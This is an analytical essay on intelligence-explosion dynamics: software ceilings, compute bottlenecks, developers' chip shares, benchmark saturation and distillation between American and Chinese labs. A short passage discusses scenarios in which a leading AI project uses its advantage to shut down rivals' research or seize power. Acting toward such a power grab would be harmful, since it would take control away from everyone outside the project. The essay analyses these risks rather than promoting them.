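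If Anthropic and an equally fast rival had both doubled their speed at the same moment, the gap between them in index points would stay the same, and the time lag would soon be half as long. Showing that Anthropic was pulling away would require measuring its rivals in the same way and finding that they were now improving more slowly than Anthropic. Nobody has had comparable access to OpenAI, Google or the Chinese developers, and public comparisons leave out rivals' best unreleased models.

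McCandlish wrote that Anthropic made the redactions because revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He evidently thinks that at least some of the methods would work elsewhere. If he is right, how long any advantage lasts would depend partly on Anthropic keeping those methods secret.

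## Limits on further improvement

Followers can catch up without copying anything if improvements become harder to find, but how completely they catch up depends on what kind of limit the leader meets. Returns may fall gradually, so that each improvement takes more research than the last but there is always another to find. Or software may have a ceiling, the most anyone could get from a given set of chips however much research they did. Sometimes progress only appears to have stopped, because a model that answers every question on a test correctly cannot score any higher even if it is still getting better.

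In the earlier example with a returns parameter r of 0.5, returns fell gradually and software could improve without limit. The ratio between the two developers' software levels fell almost to 1, but the difference between those levels never shrank. A limit on software would remove that difference too.

### Two developers under the same ceiling

In the next example, the leader and follower climb the same S-shaped curve six months apart. The leader starts at level 1 and the ceiling is 1,000. Each developer's software level doubles every four months at first. Its percentage growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling, so at level 500 the rate is about half what it was at the start. After t months the leader's level is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t/4)).

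| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 31 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 506 | 266 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 853 | 672 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 970 | 921 | 1.05 |

The ceiling has little effect for the first 20 months. At month 20 the leader is still growing at 97 per cent of its starting rate, so nobody watching its progress could tell that a ceiling existed or where it was. The ratio between the two levels then falls quickly, but the difference between them keeps growing until month 43, when it reaches about 254.

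Faster progress makes the gap much larger but also ends it sooner. If both developers' software at first doubled every month and the follower stayed six months behind, the leader would start out 64 times as good. As both neared the limit on improvement, that ratio would fall to 32 by month 10 and 1.06 by month 20.

If the leader and its followers all reached the limit on how much useful work software can get from each chip, the followers would have closed only the part of the gap that came from software. A leader with ten times as many chips could still do ten times as much work.

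### How far away the ceiling might be

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how much further AI software could improve. They imagined AI that could replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and asked how much more efficient that AI's training could become on the same chips.

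They used human learning as a benchmark. They estimated that a brain performs about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and assumed that developers would train the first such AI with about 10^28, or 10,000 times as many. Given the uncertainty, they allowed for a ratio anywhere from 100 to a million. They then guessed how far a learner could improve on a person.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Guessed gain |
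|---|---|
| Learning from far more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between learners | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high ones gives about 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden thought the high figure extreme and suspected that it counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10 billion. Combining this range with the gap between the AI and a human learner puts the ceiling between a million and 10^16 times the AI's starting efficiency. The largest measured gain they knew of was about a hundredfold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

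In their model, progress starts to slow well before the ceiling. They set r at 1.2 in the middle case and lowered it by the same amount each time software efficiency doubled, so that it reached zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is at the middle of their range, r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow once training is about 70 times as efficient, a sixth of the way to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. They concede that r could fall much sooner, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

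Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different inputs and found about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here is the amount that better software and added compute together have recently produced in a year. Because they attribute half of that to software, three years of progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software improvements.

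At these speeds, a six-month lag would leave a follower much further behind. Davidson and Houlden measure progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently software uses it, and they say it has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, a leader six months ahead has about three times the follower's effective compute. If the leader made three years of progress in one year, the same six months would give it about 30 times as much, and at ten years of progress in one year, 100,000 times as much.

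A ceiling on software improvement limits how far ahead a leader can get. If software could improve by at most a factor of a million, a leader could never be more than a million times ahead of a follower that had just automated its own research, however fast the leader improved.

Some readers objected that the paper's statistics made its conclusions look more certain than its inputs justified. One asked why the range for a better learning algorithm should be 3 to 30 and not 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. Davidson agreed that this guess was especially ungrounded and that the range for the ceiling should probably be wider, but said that explicit numbers let others see his assumptions and change them. When he raised the upper limit on software gains beyond human learning from 10^10 to 10^16 times, the chance of more than three years of progress in one year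 barely changed, but the chance of more than ten years rose by roughly ten percentage points.

The 60 per cent estimate depends little on where the ceiling is. It depends more on r and on how much AI researchers would speed up the work at first. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 times for this initial speed-up, based partly on a survey of five researchers who estimated that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

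Another reader pointed out that much recent progress came from training models on existing text, such as books and the internet, a gain that AI researchers could not repeat. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses, though he thought AI researchers might make up for the lack of new text by writing material that taught particular skills better. If they could not, returns would fall faster than the model assumes, and followers would catch up sooner.

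### Better chips and more chips

A ceiling on software depends on the chips available, so better chips, or more of them, would raise it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the methods that produce AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them.

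| Loop | Main delay | Room to raise effective compute | Chance of accelerating by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About a trillion times | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce enough new chips | About a million times | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 100,000 times | About 80% |

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent with the first two loops together, and about 90 per cent with all three. These estimates exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

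Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains where the room for improvement comes from. The software figure partly reuses Davidson and Houlden's guesses, so it does not independently support them. The chip technology figure is based on Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing needs to erase one bit of information. At about ten erasures per calculation, a chip at that limit could do 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, while today's chips do about 10^13. The current kind of chip seems able to improve only about 200-fold.

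Forethought bases its limit on chip production on the energy available to AI chips, which use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together these would allow chip production to grow about 300,000 times.

These are physical limits, and Forethought says that progress could slow long before reaching them. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, examines a nearer obstacle, a shortage of skilled people. It concludes that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 calculations in total by 2034. Robots and AI might ease the shortage, but only once they can build and run chip factories.

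The delays give followers a chance to catch up. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, AI rapidly improves its own software about a thousandfold, then software progress stalls, and the gains from better and more chips start slowly some time later. They estimate that it takes about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. A follower six months behind could close most of the software gap while the leader waited for new chips.

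When those chips arrived, the leader would pull ahead again unless the follower could get them too. If the new chips were twice as good, the leader in the example above would go from 1.05 times as good as the follower at month 60 to about 2.1 times as good. The chips could also make new software improvements possible, and the leader would be first to look for them.

A stall might also change who leads, because a country that was behind in software might be ahead in whatever progress depended on next. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion in the United States, where most AI compute is. Continuing the explosion through better chips would depend on countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply much of the chip industry. If progress came to depend on building factories, they think China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a large part,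 because they have strong industry and permissive rules.

### Catching up in time

In the S-curve example, the follower reaches every level six months after the leader, just as it would without a ceiling. If some use of AI, such as disabling a rival's air defences, required level 500, the leader would reach it at month 40 and the follower at month 46, so the leader would still have six months to act.

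The ceiling argument therefore works against the dominance doctrine's claim that any gap could only grow. It works less well against Bostrom and Kokotajlo, whose arguments depend only on the leader being far enough ahead for a while. In the faster version of the example, the leader reaches level 500 at month 10, when the follower is at about 16. The follower draws nearly level within a year, but this is no help if the leader has already used its advantage to shut down the follower's research. Davidson and colleagues mention a similar danger within countries, where the leaders of the front-running project might use its AI to seize power.

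A low ceiling on software improvement would protect the follower better than a high one. If disabling the defences required level 2,000 and the ceiling were below that, neither developer could do it with software alone, and the leader would have to wait for better chips.

A leader might also stall because its approach could not be improved further, even though better software was possible. Davidson and Houlden leave out radically new kinds of AI, which could remove the ceiling in their model. A follower might find such an approach first, and the leader's older software would then lose value, as Britain's older battleships did after the *Dreadnought*.

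### When a test is full

Outsiders judge these gaps mainly by test scores, which can stop rising while AI keeps improving. For example, on a test with 50 problems, each harder than the last, the leader's model might solve the first 40 and the follower's the first 30, scoring 80 and 60 per cent. If a year later the leader's model could solve the first 80 problems of a longer test and the follower's the first 50, both would score 100 per cent on the original. The gap would have grown from 10 problems to 30, but outsiders would think the follower had caught up.

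This has become a practical problem in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems that can take a specialist days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an early leading score of 13 per cent, for GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a best score of 38 per cent. Both scores predate a June 2026 overhaul that corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

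OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which would be 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. In September 2026 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had seen some of the problems. But advance access probably doesn't explain the rise in scores, because GPT-5.4 Pro had done better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had not seen (55 per cent) than on those it had (25 per cent).

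From now on, the gap between Astra's Tier 4 score and a rival's can only narrow, whatever happens to the gap in ability. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a harder test that leaves much more room for higher scores. It contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. With a budget of $300 a problem, Astra solved two (3 per cent) and the other four models solved none. A score of zero also hides differences, since a model that nearly solved ten problems scores the same as one that made no progress.

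Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved by the end of October, by people or by AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Later models may have been trained on those proofs, so a follower could raise its score by learning the leader's answers. Epoch AI's remedy is to compare such models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended, which leaves fewer problems as more are solved.

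## Compute as a cap on the leader

A leader might run short of chips long before it ran out of possible software improvements. AI researchers run on chips, and they need more chips to test their ideas by training trial models. Human researchers need chips only for the tests. OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A large staff of AI researchers would compete with both uses for the same chips.

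Small tests can give misleading results. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many software ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If only large tests can show whether an idea works, a developer with a million AI researchers may have far more ideas than it has the compute to test. Cunningham and colleagues list separate shortages that could weaken the feedback loop: human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers themselves.

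### What unlimited research labour could add

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with this formula:

- Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is the compute available for it, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much compute matters. The formula raises each input to the power ρ (rho), takes a weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ.

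ρ measures how easily researchers and chips can replace each other. At ρ = 1, some fixed number of researchers can replace a chip. Below 0, the two are complements, like bakers and ovens. A bakery with one oven gains something from a second baker but almost nothing from a tenth.

If K and L both start at 1, Y does too. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labour grows. With ρ at −0.4, for example, a thousand times as much labour gives 1,000^−0.4, or about 0.06. As the labour term shrinks, Y approaches α^(1/ρ) × K, so unlimited labour multiplies the pace of research by at most α^(1/ρ). In the table, α is 0.5.

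| Research labour multiplied by | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Any amount | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

Davidson, who worked on Forethought's estimates of r, cites economists' values of ρ for other industries, which range from −1.2 to −0.15. Those values would cap the gain at a factor of about 2 to about 100.

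A cap of this kind breaks the rule that progress accelerates whenever the returns parameter r is above 1, because the rule assumes that better software keeps adding useful research labour. Under a cap, extra labour soon stops being useful. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for accelerating progress in each case. If ρ is above 0, r only has to be above 1. If ρ is exactly 0 and α is 0.5, r has to be above 2. If ρ is below 0, progress on fixed chips runs away only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed team of people could then produce runaway progress without any AI.

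### What the cap does to a lead

Suppose the leader and the follower have both automated their research, and both have far more AI researchers than their chips can keep busy with experiments. Each developer's pace is then close to α^(1/ρ) × K. Since α^(1/ρ) is the same for both, their relative speed is close to the ratio of their research compute. At ρ = −0.4, and taking the follower's labour as 100, a leader with twice the follower's chips and 20 times as many researchers works about 2.5 times as fast. With unlimited researchers on both sides, it works twice as fast.

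Once the leader has automated, it can work up to 5.7 times as fast as a follower with the same chips, until the follower automates too.

A leader with more chips could still keep a lead. If the leader has twice as many chips as a rival, they start with equal software, and neither copies the other, the leader gets another six months ahead every year, while the ratio of their software levels gradually rises to 2 and stays there.

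A single company would find it harder to stay ahead of all its rivals combined. If the leader had 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, the rest of the world would have four times as much. Rivals who had automated AI research, used all of that compute for it and shared everything they found would advance four times as fast as the leader.

The leader's rivals probably wouldn't pool all their chips and share all their discoveries. If the leader had 20 per cent of research compute, sixteen secretive rivals with 5 per cent each would work at a quarter of its speed and waste many of their chips making the same discoveries. Four rivals with 20 per cent each would match the leader individually. A leader with a 20 per cent share could therefore be well ahead of every rival or ahead of none, and only a leader with more than half of all research compute could count on outpacing the rest combined.

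### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's latest estimates of individual developers' compute use are for December 2025. They are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. The last column divides each estimate by the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents estimated to be running worldwide in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

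| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, millions | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

OpenAI was probably the largest user, but about eight times as much compute was running elsewhere. If installing new chips takes longer than Epoch AI assumed, only about 12 million may have been running, and every share would be a third higher. Much of the compute outside OpenAI is used to recommend videos and advertisements, generate images, or run models that anyone can download, rather than for research on frontier models. OpenAI had about 28 per cent of the compute used by the five developers in the table.

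Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Google holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the chips they rent as the cloud companies'. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Google and SpaceXAI both compete with Anthropic, so a developer that pulled ahead on rented chips would depend on companies with a reason to stop it.

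Countries differ much more in their share of compute than companies do. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The American share is also rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

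Those figures imply an American advantage of about seven to one, but 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly 16 to one. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report on work by the Institute for Progress in Washington, says that the 16-fold figure refers to compute for training AI. It adds that Chinese developers can use about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, counting smuggled chips and those they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

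Chinese models are nevertheless only about six months behind. If research speed were proportional to compute and nothing offset the deficit, a seven- or 16-fold disadvantage should have produced a much longer lag by now. Copying is an obvious possible explanation, but compute may also matter less to research than the cap implies.

### The dispute over how scarce chips are

Davidson doubts that values of ρ from other industries are a good guide to AI research, because they come from cases where the mix of workers and machines changed modestly, while automation might multiply research labour by many factors of ten. He thinks ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. Forethought's analysis had assumed 0, which he now considers a little too high. He thinks a shortage of chips is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after software has improved by a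 few factors of ten. He very tentatively put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

One commenter thought even this gave the formula too much credit. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. If neither input could replace the other, labour should have become extremely scarce long ago. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share clearly did not shrink. Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against the simple version of the formula.

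Another reader replied that compute had become vastly cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have shifted toward it even if it were a poor substitute for researchers. Judging how well compute replaces researchers therefore requires comparing the change in the mix of the two with the change in their relative prices.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ = 1/(1−ρ), for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 observations, each of one company in one year. The elasticity is the percentage by which companies raise their compute per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

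Their first estimate is 2.58, which means researchers can easily substitute for compute and there is no cap. When they replaced compute with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a company could afford, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

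The answers differ on whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements. This is because compute got cheaper, but frontier models grew faster than its price fell. Companies bought more compute as its price fell relative to the cost of a researcher, as one would expect if the two were substitutes. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher, and companies spent more on them too, which fits complements.

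The data cannot settle which version is right. The four companies did not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also shakier than it looks. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, which is below their dividing line of 1 but too close to distinguish from it. With equal weights, 0.89 would mean a cap of more than 300 times, which would hardly constrain anything. They describe the result as qualitatively unchanged, which seems to understate the difference.

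Davidson takes the version with near-frontier experiments more seriously than the simple one, because the number of such experiments a company can run has probably not grown much, so the argument from history does not apply to it. The commenter replied by imagining a company with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times as slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. That company would presumably progress roughly ten times as slowly. By the same reasoning, staff who thought ten times as fast and were all as good as the best should speed up progress by a similar factor, unless the returns to better research labour happen to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

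Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the frontier version, though he did not think it decisive. A defender can reply that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas real researchers complain that they have too few. But this reply holds only if extra chips would be worthless to the slow company, which Davidson found hard to accept. He also raised a limit that has little to do with the number of chips. If experiments have to run one after another and each takes a minimum time, a developer can run only so many a day.

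### Advances that need scale

Some software advances help more when a developer uses more compute. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. In training runs of 10^15 calculations, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same result. At 3 × 10^16 calculations, it needed 26 times as much. If that trend continued to 10^23 calculations, the LSTM would need more than 20,000 times as much.

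In that extrapolation, most of the gain since the LSTM comes from just two advances of this kind, the Transformer and a later change in the balance between model size and training data. Some of the apparently steady stream of discoveries may therefore be two old ones that paid off more each year as developers trained larger models. If so, past estimates of r wrongly attribute gains from chips to research, and r is lower than it seems.

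The extrapolation starts from experiments of at most 10^18 calculations and extends them by five orders of magnitude. Better training data also explains much of the recent progress, and a developer might keep improving its data without larger training runs. The Epoch AI essay also argues that software has been improving about tenfold a year, faster than the threefold in the studies behind earlier estimates of r, and this correction raises r. On balance, its author finds a software explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in a year. That is within Davidson's range of 10 to 40 per cent for much the same event, so the two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest.

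Advances that need scale make it harder for the leader to accelerate on the chips it has, but they also reduce what a follower with less compute gains from the same idea. If a follower could do a training run of 10^15 calculations and the leader one 30 times as large, switching to the Transformer would multiply the follower's effective compute by 6.3 and the leader's by 26. The 30-fold gap in compute would become a gap of about 120-fold in effective compute, even though both were using the same published design.

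### Ways round the cap

Forethought pointed out that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If useful experiments multiplied as fast as software improved, K in the formula would rise along with L and there would be no fixed cap. The leader could accelerate on the same chips whenever r was above 1, and its relative speed would depend on its software as well as its hardware. Whitfill and Wu explain that this may fail because better software makes the next frontier model more powerful by the same factor, so a test near the size of that model uses as many chips as before. Forethought's argument works only if developers can learn enough from experiments much smaller than frontier models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out shortages of chips for experiments, so its conditions for an explosion concern only whether AI can replace human thinking.

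AI might also design better chips, but someone would still have to manufacture them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip production was already a binding constraint on AI in 2026. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A leader with a better design would have to wait for the same production capacity as its rivals.

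The leader could at least keep its chip designs to itself, as Google largely does with its TPUs, which supply about three quarters of its compute. Chip design can also help with particular kinds of work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A change like that would let AI agents doing research think more, but it may do less for the experiments they want to run.

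A successful developer can buy or rent a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its compute each year, while the world total has tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent of the world's compute and kept growing that much faster than the total, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Fourfold annual growth from there would require spending to more than double every year. Money can therefore raise the cap quickly over the next few years, while the leader's share is small, but it will be less effective in the longer run.

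Governments can change the shares of compute directly, either by cutting off rivals or by pooling what their own companies have. The United States is trying to cut off China. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. But ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

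China could not easily replace those chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

Pooling compute would matter more. If the US government gave one project every AI chip in the country, that project would have about two and a half times as much compute as the rest of the world combined, based on Epoch AI's figure of 72 per cent for the American share. Compute would then hardly limit the government, although it limits individual American companies. But the government would have to take the chips from the customers and researchers now using them, and it does not necessarily control who uses chips on its territory. According to ChinaTalk, the November rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent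 chips in Virginia.

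## Copying the leader's models

Copying may help explain why Chinese models are only about six months behind American ones despite China's shortage of compute. Much of the debate is about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation matters for the argument about self-improvement because it could pass a leader's advances to its rivals even if AI made them and nobody outside the company understood them.

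### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the one they are training the student. Distillation usually involves four steps:

1. The developer gathers a large set of tasks in an area it wants to improve, such as mathematics problems or faulty programs to repair.
2. It gives the tasks to the teacher and records the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if that is visible.
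3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the programs to see if they work.
4. It trains the student to predict the recorded answers word by word, much as language models first learn to predict text from the internet.

The developer can then improve the student model further with its own training. Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate that how advanced a model becomes depends heavily on how much high-quality data it is trained on, so researchers like methods that produce such data automatically. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

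A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from and relies more on reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

Learning by trial and error takes a lot of computation because a model learns little from a problem until it solves it. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from. If the leader's model solves the problem half the time, it will produce a correct solution in about two attempts, and the follower's model can learn from every step of that solution. The follower therefore avoids most of the searching that the leader had to do.

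Hindustan Times cites a published result from DeepSeek, which trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. DeepSeek owned both models, so the result shows how well the technique can work but not how much anyone gained by copying a rival. It also covers only one skill in a small model that started from a low score. Matching a frontier model would take far more data.

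Some AI researchers think people overstate the importance of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that examples from a frontier model give a new model a very good start in reasoning but are not the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that most distillation is fairly harmless, because developers use a strong model mainly to clean up and refine data they already have.

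Followers can also rebuild an advance without using the leader's model, so stopping distillation would not prevent this kind of copying. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several developers likewise built reasoning models after OpenAI released the first one.

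### What Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, each made up of one request and the model's answer. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them. The last column of the table shows each count divided by the number of days it covers.

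| Firm | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The counts add up to about 190 million, which Hindustan Times reports as more than 180 million messages in five months. Because the counts cover different periods, the totals are a poor guide to who collected fastest. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek collected more than three times as fast on the days Anthropic counted. Anthropic gave no counts for the other two developers, SenseTime and MiniMax.

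An exchange may also be much smaller than one of DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples. An AI system might need 100 exchanges with the developer's computer to repair a large program. If every task took that many exchanges, 190 million exchanges would amount to 1.9 million finished tasks.

Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to train several versions of its Qwen models. It also says that in its own experiments distillation produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these firms collected, and that the gains spread to subjects the exchanges hardly covered. If so, a follower does not have to copy each of the leader's skills separately.

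*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, warns that Anthropic's earlier counts were a company's allegations, which nobody had independently verified. The same caution applies to the September counts. SCSP adds that test scores cannot distinguish gains from distillation from what Chinese engineers achieved themselves. Anthropic is well placed to count the requests it received, but much less able to judge how much they improved another developer's model. According to Interconnects, the uses Anthropic described in February would have had a "very mixed" effect.

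Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with these firms and, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic itself agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, according to Fortune (2026). Hindustan Times reports that few Chinese researchers think it is wrong to train on American models, since American companies built those models from internet text that they took for free.

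China denies the American accusation, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), and several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress. In August, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, defended distillation as a legitimate practice that keeps AI open to the world. A Fudan University commentary (2026) argued that a White House memo on the subject was meant to keep access to advanced AI in line with American interests. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened "countermeasures" in September if the United States tried to constrain its models.

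### How far behind China would be without copying

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how large the American lead would be if Chinese developers could not distil American models. According to ChinaTalk, IFP used AI's past improvement with added compute to calculate that a 16-fold American advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, from scarce evidence that included DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

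80,000 Hours compares recovering 6.5 months to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison works if every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. A 16-fold compute advantage worth 13 months is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, or four times the compute.

Other estimates are proportionally similar. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The newspaper puts the present gap at three to six months, so Khan's estimate implies a gap of almost six to 12 months. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months builds on IFP's work, so it doesn't independently support it.

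ChinaTalk also describes advantages for followers besides distillation. Developers at the frontier pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which sellers offer much more cheaply a few months later. A follower that waits can get the same result for a tenth of the price and spend the savings on something else. It can also adopt methods that the leader has already proven. ChinaTalk estimates that the true American lead is about two months longer than comparisons of released models suggest, because American companies delay releasing their best models. The 13-to-14-month figure appears to leave out those two months.

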